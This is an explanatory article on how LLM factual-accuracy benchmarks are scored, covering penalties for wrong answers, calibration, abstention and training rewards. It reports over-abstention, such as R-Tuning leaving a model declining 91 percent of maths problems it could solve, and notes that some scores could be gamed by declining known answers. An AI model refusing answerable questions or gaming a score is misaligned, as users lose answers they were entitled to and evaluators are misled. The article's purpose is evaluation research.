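| F-score | 8.6 | 8.2 | 62.2 | 57.6 |
| Net score | −81.9 | −14.5 | 24.6 | 21.2 |
| Hallucination rate | 99.0 | 20.7 | 97.9 | 69.8 |

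GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku have almost the same F-score on SimpleQA, but per hundred questions, GPT-4o-mini gave about 71 more wrong answers and only 3.5 more right ones. Most people who had to rely on the answers would not call these models equally good.

The guessing threshold explains the near tie. GPT-4o-mini attempted about 74 more questions per hundred than Claude 3 Haiku. If we treat these as additions to Haiku's attempts, 4.7 percent of them were right. That is just above the threshold of 4.1 percent, half of Haiku's F-score, so the extra attempts raised the score slightly. When a model's F-score is this low, a guess with a 1 in 20 chance of being right raises it.

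The net score separates the two models clearly, and would still do so with a much smaller penalty. Two models have equal penalty scores when k equals the difference in their right answers divided by the difference in their wrong answers, which here is 3.5/70.9, or about 0.05. Claude 3 Haiku is ahead if a wrong answer does more than a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

The penalty matters more on SimpleDevQA. GPT-4o gave 8.3 more right answers per hundred than Claude 3.5 Haiku and 4.9 more wrong ones. It leads on accuracy, F-score and net score, but Claude 3.5 Haiku overtakes it when the penalty exceeds 8.3/4.9, or about 1.7. A developer who wants a model to answer only when it is at least 63 percent likely to be right (the threshold for that penalty) should narrowly prefer Claude 3.5 Haiku.

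But at a penalty of 1.7, both models score slightly below zero, because they are right on about 62 percent of their attempts, just short of what they need to break even. By these figures, Claude 3.5 Haiku overtakes GPT-4o only at penalties where declining every question would score better than either model. The hallucination rate, by contrast, puts Claude 3.5 Haiku 28 points ahead, because GPT-4o almost never declined and so nearly all its failures were wrong answers.

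The crossover at 1.7 is also a rough estimate, because with 2,740 questions each share of wrong answers has a standard error of about one percentage point. The order would reverse at a penalty of about 1.2 if the true gap in wrong answers were 7 points instead of 4.9, and at about 2.8 if the gap were 3 points.

### A model that always declines

When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, they noted that a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36, because only three models had a net score above zero.

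They add that no model they tested came close to this strategy. The most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions, and the next attempted 65 percent. Very small models may since have come closer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1 percent. Its name suggests about a billion parameters, and a model that small can store few of the specialised facts in the benchmark, so it almost certainly declined nearly every question. On the leaderboard for the newer question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. Someone choosing a model by hallucination rate alone might therefore pick one that can answer very few questions.

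Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could use a penalty of 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0. A model that always declines would still score 0, but more real models would rank above it, since they would only need more than one right answer for every two wrong ones.

The smaller penalty would also reorder the real models. At launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so about 49 percent of its replies were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on 16 percent and wrong on about 22 percent. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scores about −10 and Haiku about −6, so Haiku is ahead. With a penalty of 0.5, GPT-5 leads by about 14 to 5. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.8.

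Besides correcting an oddity in the ranking, the proposal would lower the guessing threshold from 50 to 33 percent and favour models that have more knowledge but guess more often.

Artificial Analysis uses a different combination in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models based on nine benchmarks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience contributes 15 percent of the index, with 10 points from accuracy and 5 from 1 minus the hallucination rate. The index does not use the net score.

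This combination is generous to a model that always declines, which gets all 5 points for its hallucination rate of zero. A model that attempts every question has a hallucination rate of 100 percent if it makes even one mistake, so it has to get half the questions right to earn the same 5 points.

The combined score can even rise when a model declines questions it could answer correctly. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8 scores 8 points for accuracy. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60 percent, which adds 2 points for a total of 10. If it declined two of the questions it had answered correctly, it would score 7.8 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate would fall to 12/22, which would add 2.27 points for a total of 10.07.

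The gain is tiny, and a developer is unlikely to train a model to exploit it. It appears only when the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions that the model fails to answer correctly, so it becomes more likely as accuracy rises. The net score does not have this flaw, because a model always loses a point when it declines a question it knows the answer to.

### Choosing a penalty

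In principle, the penalty is the harm a wrong answer does, compared with no answer, divided by the good a right answer does. In the earlier examples, it would be about 0.06 for the function name that takes ten seconds to test and about 80, more than a thousand times as large, for the wrong default that takes four hours to track down.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect likely harm, but call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Published penalties are therefore conventions, chosen for different purposes. Jackson and colleagues use a penalty of 1. Wei and colleagues discuss 9 as an example, and none of the models they tested in 2024 would have scored above zero with that penalty.

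*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to compare commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It justifies this penalty on the grounds that a company's knowledge-base assistant should answer when it is at least 80 percent confident and otherwise decline. This is a better way to choose a penalty than picking a round number, because people can more easily say how confident an assistant should be than how many points to deduct for an error. The systems receive ordinary questions and are not told about the penalty, so the test measures how cautious they are as sold, but not whether they would adjust if asked to be more or less careful.

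Using several penalties avoids relying on one, but averaging the results introduces another choice. Moon reports scores on two scales. The penalty scale is the penalty score with k = t/(1 − t). On the reward scale, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. The scales are linked by a simple formula:

reward score = t + (1 − t) × penalty score.

The penalty and reward scales rank models in the same order at any single threshold t, but averaging over several thresholds can make their rankings differ. For example, the two SimpleDevQA models can be scored with penalties of 0, 1 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 50 and 90 percent. For the same replies, GPT-4o averages −0.62 and Claude 3.5 Haiku −0.54 on the penalty scale, so Haiku ranks first. On the reward scale, GPT-4o averages 0.62 and Haiku 0.60, so GPT-4o ranks first.

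On the penalty scale, each error at the strictest threshold subtracts 9 points, so that threshold outweighs the other two in an average. On the reward scale, every score lies between 0 and 1, but a model that always declines scores 0.9 at the strictest threshold, so a perfect model can gain only 0.1 by answering. Moon reports both scales wherever a conclusion depends on the choice. A designer who prefers a single average should say which scale it uses, though a table with one column for each threshold would make the average unnecessary.

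### Why the raw counts matter

Anyone who has the three counts can calculate every score in this section, with any penalty, but can't recover the counts from a single score. Yang and colleagues define correct, incorrect and not attempted as separate measures for CodeSimpleQA, but their main table reports only F-scores. It gives GPT-5 an F-score of 67.2 percent, which is consistent with net scores from 34.4 to 50.6. If GPT-5 attempted every question, it got 67.2 percent right and 32.8 percent wrong, for a net score of 34.4. If it made no errors, it got 50.6 percent right and declined the rest, for a net score of 50.6.

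That table doesn't show whether GPT-5 is suitable for work in which errors have serious consequences. It also doesn't show whether a model's higher F-score comes from more knowledge or just more guessing, because the F-score has a low guessing threshold for most of the models listed.

Two suitable measures are often enough to recover the counts as percentages. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that GPT-5 was right on 64.3 percent of its attempts and had an F-score of 59.7. These figures imply that it got about 56 percent of all the questions right and about 31 percent wrong, and did not attempt about 13 percent. On AA-Omniscience's leaderboard, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the net score. The remaining responses are partial answers and abstentions, which cannot be separated using these scores, so a benchmark with four grades should publish all four counts.

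Published counts also let readers catch mistakes. Wei and colleagues report 38.2 percent accuracy for GPT-4o and 38.0 percent for correct given attempted. The second figure cannot be lower than the first, because both divide the same number of correct answers and the second divides by fewer questions. Recalculating it from their published shares gives 38.6 percent, and with that figure their F-score of 38.4 is right.

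*From Conversation to Evaluation* contains a mistake with a larger effect. Its discussion gives Claude 3.5 Haiku an F-score of 0.623, but its results table lists 0.623 as correct given attempted and 0.576 as the F-score. The discussion makes the same substitution for three other models, but this changes little because they declined so few questions that the two measures almost coincide. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined far more, so the wrong figure would put it level with GPT-4o on F-score when it was more than four points behind.

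## Whether models can tell when to decline

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined or only partly answered 14 percent of SimpleDevQA's difficult questions, but the three published counts do not show whether it would have got those questions wrong. Declining helps only if the model declines questions it would probably get wrong, so it must be able to roughly estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right.

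### Two ways to measure confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 75 percent confidence, three quarters should be correct. To test this, researchers need a number for the model's confidence in each answer.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. In 2024, Wei and colleagues told OpenAI's models to give their "best guess" at each SimpleQA question along with a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured each group's accuracy. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones.

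The other way is to ask the same question many times. A model picks its words partly at random, so if it is unsure of a fact, its answers tend to vary. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and took the most frequent answer. The more often the model gave that answer, the more likely it was to be right. For o1-preview, the best calibrated of the models, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, so an answer given 60 times was right about 60 percent of the time. These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. The check that Kalai and colleagues used, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree, is a version that takes less computation.

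Gauging a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer has its own problems with programming questions. Wei and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if the text matched, so "pycache_prefix=PATH" and "pycache_prefix=DIR" would count as different answers and make the model look less sure than it is. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by grouping replies by meaning. A harder problem is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time, for example by inventing a method that fits the library's naming conventions.

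SimpleDevQA's test uses stated confidence. *From Conversation to Evaluation* reports results for six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, four of them from the Qwen2.5 family. All six were overconfident, but their accuracy rose with stated confidence. The paper suggests that developers can get better answers by choosing those with higher stated confidence. The results support this, although a stated confidence of 90 percent does not mean a 90 percent chance of being correct.

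Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence, and 80 are right. A difficulty filter then removes 50 of the questions because four strong models all answered them correctly. The model probably did well on those too, with perhaps 47 right. That leaves 33 right answers out of 50, or 66 percent, so the model now looks overconfident by 14 points. The paper's main results used the difficult questions, but it does not specify whether the confidence test did too. SimpleQA's writers also selected questions that models had got wrong. Both tests may therefore exaggerate how overconfident models are on the questions people ordinarily ask.

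Researchers often reduce the mismatch to one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|.

To abstain well, a model needs higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A low calibration error does not guarantee this. A model that is right half the time and always states 50 percent confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is no help in choosing which questions to decline. A common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and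 1 is perfect.

### Over-abstention

There are four possibilities when a model meets a question:

| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Correct | Not attempted (over-abstention) |
| Model does not know the answer | Incorrect, or correct by luck | Not attempted (justified) |

The three grades distinguish fairly well between the outcomes in the first column, but both outcomes in the second column get the same grade. The published counts therefore don't show over-abstention, which is declining a question that the model would have answered correctly.

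Running the benchmark twice can reveal whether a model can tell when to decline. The model is allowed to decline in the first run and must answer every question in the second. The two prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses such a pair, where one prompt tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain and the other asks only for an answer.

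Here is an invented example with two models and 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First run: right, wrong, declined | 50, 20, 30 | 50, 20, 30 |
| Second run: right answers to the 30 declined questions | 3 | 15 |
| Share of declined questions it could answer | 10% | 50% |
| Net score in first run | 30 | 30 |
| Net score if it had answered everything | 6 | 30 |

The models have the same scores on the first run. But model A declined questions that it would nearly always have got wrong, which raised its net score by 24 points. Declining did not raise model B's net score, and its users missed 15 right answers. Still, model B did not decline at random. It was right on 71 percent of the questions it answered, so if it had declined at random, it would have got about 21 of the 30 declined questions right, rather than 15.

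Some right answers in the second run will be lucky guesses, so one forced answer is weak evidence about a single question. Repeating the forced run gives an estimate of the model's chance of answering each question correctly, which one can then compare with the guessing threshold of the score in use.

The SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation for a real model. GPT-5-mini left about 63 percent of the questions unanswered, and telling it to make its best guess raised its accuracy from 16.0 to 21.8 percent. If its other answers stayed the same, it correctly answered about 6 of every 63 questions it had previously declined, or 9 percent. It was right on 43 percent of the questions it answered without being told to guess, so it could clearly tell to some extent which questions to decline. There is little sign that it declined too often, and with a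 penalty of 1 it answered too often, if anything.

The prompt in SimpleDevQA's confidence test asks for the model's "best answer" and offers no way to decline, so the test could have served as a forced run. But each of the six models tested had left at most 2.1 percent of the difficult questions unattempted, which left almost no abstention to examine. Running the same prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku would be more informative.

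### Accuracy against the share of questions answered

With a confidence for every answer, one can go further and work out how the model would do at any level of caution. Sort the answers from most to least confident, keep only those above a cut-off, and calculate the accuracy of the ones that remain. Lowering the cut-off step by step produces a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. In this invented example, an overconfident model answers 100 questions in four groups of 25:

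| Stated confidence | Right in this group | Share answered with cut-off here | Accuracy on those | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22 of 25 | 25% | 88% | 19 |
| 85% | 16 of 25 | 50% | 76% | 26 |
| 70% | 8 of 25 | 75% | 61% | 17 |
| 40% | 4 of 25 | 100% | 50% | 0 |

If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were correct, the accuracy curve would be flat at 50 percent. If its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, accuracy would stay at 100 percent until the model had answered half the questions.

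Overconfidence does not change the curve, which depends only on the order of the answers, but it does matter when the model has to choose its own cut-off. If this model were told to answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure, it would answer the first three groups and score 17. If a developer who had measured its real accuracy set the cut-off at 80 percent instead, the model would score 26.

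An ordinary benchmark run gives only one point on each model's curve of accuracy against the share of questions attempted, which makes it hard to compare models that decline at different rates. On SimpleDevQA's difficult questions, GPT-4o attempted 99 percent and got 62.4 percent of those right, while Claude 3.5 Haiku attempted 86 percent and got 62.3 percent right. If GPT-4o had also declined the 13 percent of questions where it was least confident, its accuracy on the rest would have risen, provided its more confident answers are more often correct. GPT-4o would therefore probably be the more accurate model if both attempted 86 percent, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku declined more questions in the actual run.

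### What the benchmarks tell models to do

How often a model declines also depends on its instructions about declining. AA-Omniscience's prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues describe it as an instruction to answer only when confident, but it does not mention confidence or state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model with a 40 percent chance of being right should decline under the net score, but the prompt does not specify whether 40 percent counts as not knowing.

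The papers introducing SimpleQA, SimpleDevQA and CodeSimpleQA report no instructions for their main tests. If the models received only the questions, they were not told that they could decline. This may partly explain why 19 of the 21 models in SimpleDevQA almost never declined, whereas the most cautious model in AA-Omniscience declined 58 percent of the questions. The benchmarks also differ in their models and difficulty, so the effect of the instruction alone is unknown. Running SimpleDevQA again with AA-Omniscience's prompt could measure that effect.

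Experiments elsewhere suggest the effect could be large. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline all 100 questions drawn from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, while GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. The questions came without supporting text, and the study counted every answer as an error, so declining everything earned a perfect score. GPT-4o could surely have answered many of the questions correctly, so its score reflects how well it followed the instruction rather than whether it could tell when to decline. The study also found that, under the instruction, both GPT-4o models declined 10 percent of the items they should have answered.

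A prompt's wording also affects how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, models answered four-option questions and could abstain by choosing a fifth option, asking another model for advice, if their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent, and on only 34.4 percent above that. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80 percent of questions when the threshold was 100 percent. Testing only the first prompt might have led a researcher to conclude that Gemma could not follow a threshold.

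*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. After stating their confidence, models often answered even when the penalty for errors made abstaining the better choice. Adding an instruction to use their confidence "to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN to avoid the penalty" changed almost nothing. The paper attributes this to a deep tendency that simple prompting can't easily override. One extra sentence is a narrow test of that claim, especially given how much rewording changed Gemma's behaviour, but the result shows that a model can report low confidence and still answer.

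These experiments suggest that instructions easily change how often a model declines, as does Moon's finding that a line about the reply format raised abstention far more than a stricter threshold did. An abstention rate measured under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate under another. There is much less evidence that instructions improve a model's choice of which questions to decline.

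### Training that rewards only right answers

Training can change both how many questions a model can answer correctly and how readily it declines to answer. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open code model, in two stages for factual programming questions.

The first stage is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. To make the examples, the team collected pages about code from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. They filtered the pages for quality and grouped them by topic, and another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote question-answer pairs from them. A judge model compared each pair with its source page, and the team kept only the pairs it marked correct. This left 66.9 million pairs, about 53.6 million in English and 13.4 million in Chinese. Because of this filter, presumably few or none of the examples have an admission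 of ignorance as the right response.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight replies to each question. A reply earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that two of the eight replies are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25, so each right reply has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the other six has about −0.58. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If none of the eight replies is right, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the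 question. In neither case does training favor declining over answering wrongly.

The F-scores rose at both stages:

| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.0 | 33.9 |
| After fine-tuning | 42.3 | 39.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.2 | 42.3 |

Yang and colleagues give only F-scores for their own trained model and do not report how often it abstains. They plot all the grades for several other models and remark that the small Seed-Coder tends not to answer.

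Most of this gain must come from more answers that the judge accepts. Guessing more can also raise an F-score, but it is unlikely to explain much of the gain. The untrained Qwen model left only 1.4 percent of SimpleDevQA's difficult questions unattempted, and if it attempted a similar share of CodeSimpleQA's questions, there was almost no abstention for the training to remove. Declining more can raise an F-score too, but the reward gave the model no incentive to decline only the questions it would have got wrong. Without any new right answers, it would have had to do that for about 40 percent of the questions to raise its English score from 33.9 to 42.3.

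The training probably did little to reduce the model's caution, because the model had little to begin with. Training could have taught it when to decline, though, since the trained model still gets about 58% of English questions wrong if it answers all of them.

### Rewards that credit declining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that treats abstentions and errors differently. They also used GRPO, but gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained other models with a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The comparison applies directly to CodeSimpleQA, whose rewards are 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so both binary rewards produce the same advantages.

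In the earlier group of eight replies, the three-way reward gives the two right answers an advantage of about 1.60, the five wrong ones −0.73 and "I don't know" 0.44, so training now makes declining more likely. It does so whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group, and makes declining less likely when right answers are in the majority. The method thus pushes the model towards the 50 percent threshold without anyone telling it which facts it knows. The paper says that any group with at least one right answer discourages abstention, but this example shows that is not quite correct.

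The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the average results without retrieval, as percentages of all questions. The declined share is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | −20.9 |
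| Llama-3.1-8B, binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | −26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-way | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | −38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | −42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 5.7 |

Models trained with the binary reward gave the most correct answers and almost never abstained. The three-way reward reduced wrong answers by more than half in the Llama model and by almost four fifths in the Qwen model, but it also slightly reduced the number of correct answers.

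The models trained with the binary reward answer nearly every question, so their scores can serve as an estimate of how the models trained with the three-way reward would do if forced to answer. The binary-reward Llama model got 5.7 more questions right per 100 than the three-way model, which declined 48.5 per 100. The three-way model could therefore perhaps have answered about 12 percent of its declined questions correctly. For Qwen the figure is about 15 percent. These are rough estimates, because the different training may also have changed what the models can recall. But both figures are far below 50 percent, the accuracy at which answering breaks even with a penalty of 1, so most of the declining was justified at that penalty.

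Abstention training can make a model decline questions it could have answered, as happened with an older method called R-Tuning. R-Tuning labels a question as unknown if none of many sampled answers is right, and fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to such questions. Before R-Tuning on CRAG, a model got 83.0 percent of a set of school mathematics problems right. Afterward, it got 2.4 percent right and declined 91.3 percent. With the three-way reward, the model declined 2.7 percent of the same problems and got 84.6 percent right.

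TruthRL also tested different rewards for abstaining. A reward of a for declining sets the guessing threshold at (1 + a)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 percent. On CRAG with retrieval, the Llama model declined more often as the threshold rose, on 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 percent of the questions. TruthRL concludes that a reward of 0 is best because it gave the highest net score, 37.2, against 30.8 for −0.5 and 34.7 for 0.5. But the net score also gives abstentions 0, so it favours a model trained on the same scale. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would lead the one trained with 0 by about 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward, like the best penalty, depends on how much a user values "I don't know".

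Other work trains or tests abstention on questions that nobody could answer, which *I-CALM* distinguishes from questions that have an answer the model may fail to recall. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of unanswerable questions, with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24 percent on average. These results are only indirect evidence about programming facts, because a model might be good at detecting false premises and still fail to abstain when it cannot recall the name of an option.

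*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined many more of them and its accuracy dropped sharply. Penalties of 0.5 and 1 both helped, and the larger one helped more, but the finished model still declined 20.4 percent of the answerable questions.

A different approach is to have the model answer everything but attach an honest confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward is

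reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with 10 percent confidence loses only 0.01.

The model gains nothing by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A logarithmic penalty would not ensure this, because an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn zero.

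On a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions to be answered from supplied paragraphs, a model trained with the new reward was 62.1 percent accurate, compared with 63.0 percent for a model rewarded only for correctness. With the new reward, expected calibration error was 0.03 rather than 0.37, and AUROC was 0.69 rather than 0.50. The model's confidence was therefore useful for choosing which answers to withhold, while the confidence of the model rewarded only for correctness was no better than chance. Prompting that second model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34.

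The improvement was smaller on six datasets the model had not trained on, including SimpleQA. Its average calibration error across them was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong and 0.40 for the untrained model. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a developer to take the confidence scores literally. But the AUROC stayed at 0.68, so ranking answers by confidence remained about as informative as before.

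For a programming assistant, stated confidence has an advantage over trained abstention because the application can set different thresholds for different answers, such as a low one for a method name and a high one for a security default. Training with the three-way reward builds a single threshold into the model.

Neither study used programming questions, and the main results of both come from models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Adding credit for abstention to CodeSimpleQA's training would be simple, since the judge prompt in the paper already has three grades. But the "not attempted" grade also covers replies that are incomplete without being wrong, so a model could learn to avoid the penalty by giving vague answers instead of declining.

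## How models score on programming questions

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led AA-Omniscience v1.1 with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. Both figures cover all six of the benchmark's domains, which include law, health and business as well as software engineering. The lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, 4 percent, belonged to a different model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium effort setting. (Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers.)

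Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate was far higher, at about 57 percent. Its net score is its accuracy minus its share of wrong answers, so it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 21 percent it did not answer correctly gives the hallucination rate. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.

Claude Fable 5.2 can lead on net score despite its high hallucination rate because it answered most questions correctly, which left few to get wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon must have answered fewer correctly. The three highest net scores all belong to Claude Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, and the third is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon cannot have scored above that. Since its hallucination rate was 4 percent, its accuracy was at most about 65 percent, and it gave between one and four wrong answers per hundred questions.

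With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead. With a penalty of 9, it would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher with an accuracy of just 6 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 is the better choice for a developer who wants the most correct answers, while Gemini 4 Carbon suits one who can't tolerate wrong answers.

### A year of AA-Omniscience

The best results have improved quickly since Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark:

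| | November 2025 (version 1) | April 2026 (version 1) | December 2026 (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best net score | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Best accuracy | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 17% (Grok 4.20) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The top net score rose mostly because the models knew more. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36 percent of the questions correctly and about 31 percent wrongly, with a hallucination rate of 48 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 gave far fewer wrong answers, but only because it knew far more. When it did not have the right answer, it was no more likely to abstain than Claude 4.1 Opus.

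This comparison is slightly biased against the newer model, because the questions it still misses are presumably the hardest, and some may have faulty reference answers. If 3 percent of the reference answers were wrong, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, they could account for a quarter of Claude Fable 5.2's apparent errors.

Low hallucination rates are no longer limited to models with little knowledge. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also has a rate of 4 percent, and in October it ranked sixth on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, behind only models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

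The question set changed between April and December. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that, for version 1.1, it had removed questions that were already public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new set has 3,000 questions, half as many as the old one. Models scored 2 points lower on average, but the median drop was only 0.6, so a minority of models must have lost much more than the rest. Because scores fell, the switch explains none of the improvement since April and probably makes it look slightly smaller than it was. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the time of the switch with 48.

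### Software engineering by language

These scores are not specific to programming. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus led both overall and in software engineering. But GPT-5.1 led in business, Grok 4 led in health and science, and Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science but sixteenth overall. A model's overall rank is therefore only a rough guide to its rank in software engineering.

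The leaderboard also compares models by programming language, in a chart that colours the best model for each language green and the worst red. This shows who is ahead but not by how much. Aigazine, a news site, reported some of the numbers behind an earlier version of the chart, for models from late 2025:

| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 34 | 56 |
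| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | not reported | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 | not reported |

Both scores of 56 are well above 33, which was the best overall score on version 1 several months later. Questions about popular languages may therefore be easier for models than the benchmark's average question.

The differences between models are harder to interpret, because each language has only a fraction of the questions. The original 6,000 questions covered 42 topics, or about 140 each. If a language had that many, a net score of 56 would have a margin of error of 8 to 14 points, depending on how often the model declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.5's 22-point lead in Python is therefore probably real, but the 6-point gap between the first and third models in JavaScript could easily be due to chance.

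Developers can't get a much better figure by testing a model themselves on the public questions. The first public set had 600 questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that its results for single domains are unreliable. If a sixth of those questions were about software engineering, a model's net score in that domain could be off by about 17 points either way.

### CodeSimpleQA and SimpleDevQA

Neither Yang and colleagues nor *From Conversation to Evaluation* tested a model released in 2026 on the two benchmarks devoted to programming. The table gives F-scores as percentages for the two highest-scoring models on CodeSimpleQA and for eight models that both teams tested.

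| Model | CodeSimpleQA, Chinese | CodeSimpleQA, English | SimpleDevQA, difficult questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 62.9 | not tested |
| o3 | 62.1 | 61.2 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 53.4 | 47.5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 46.7 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6 | 40.7 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 40.0 | 33.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 54.7 |
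| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.3 | 23.1 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.0 | 24.4 | 45.3 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score of the 21 models on SimpleDevQA, followed by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 left 5.9 percent of the questions unattempted, more than any other model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, while o3-mini left only 0.4 percent. As a result, DeepSeek-R1 gave slightly fewer wrong answers than o3-mini (26.2 percent, against 27.8 percent).

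Models of late 2026 would probably do much better on both benchmarks, given that the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience has doubled since November 2025. The old results are still useful for comparing models, because the models tested on both benchmarks fall in roughly the same order, even though scores are 7 to 24 points higher on SimpleDevQA. That gap is another reason not to read any of these percentages as the share of programming facts a model knows.

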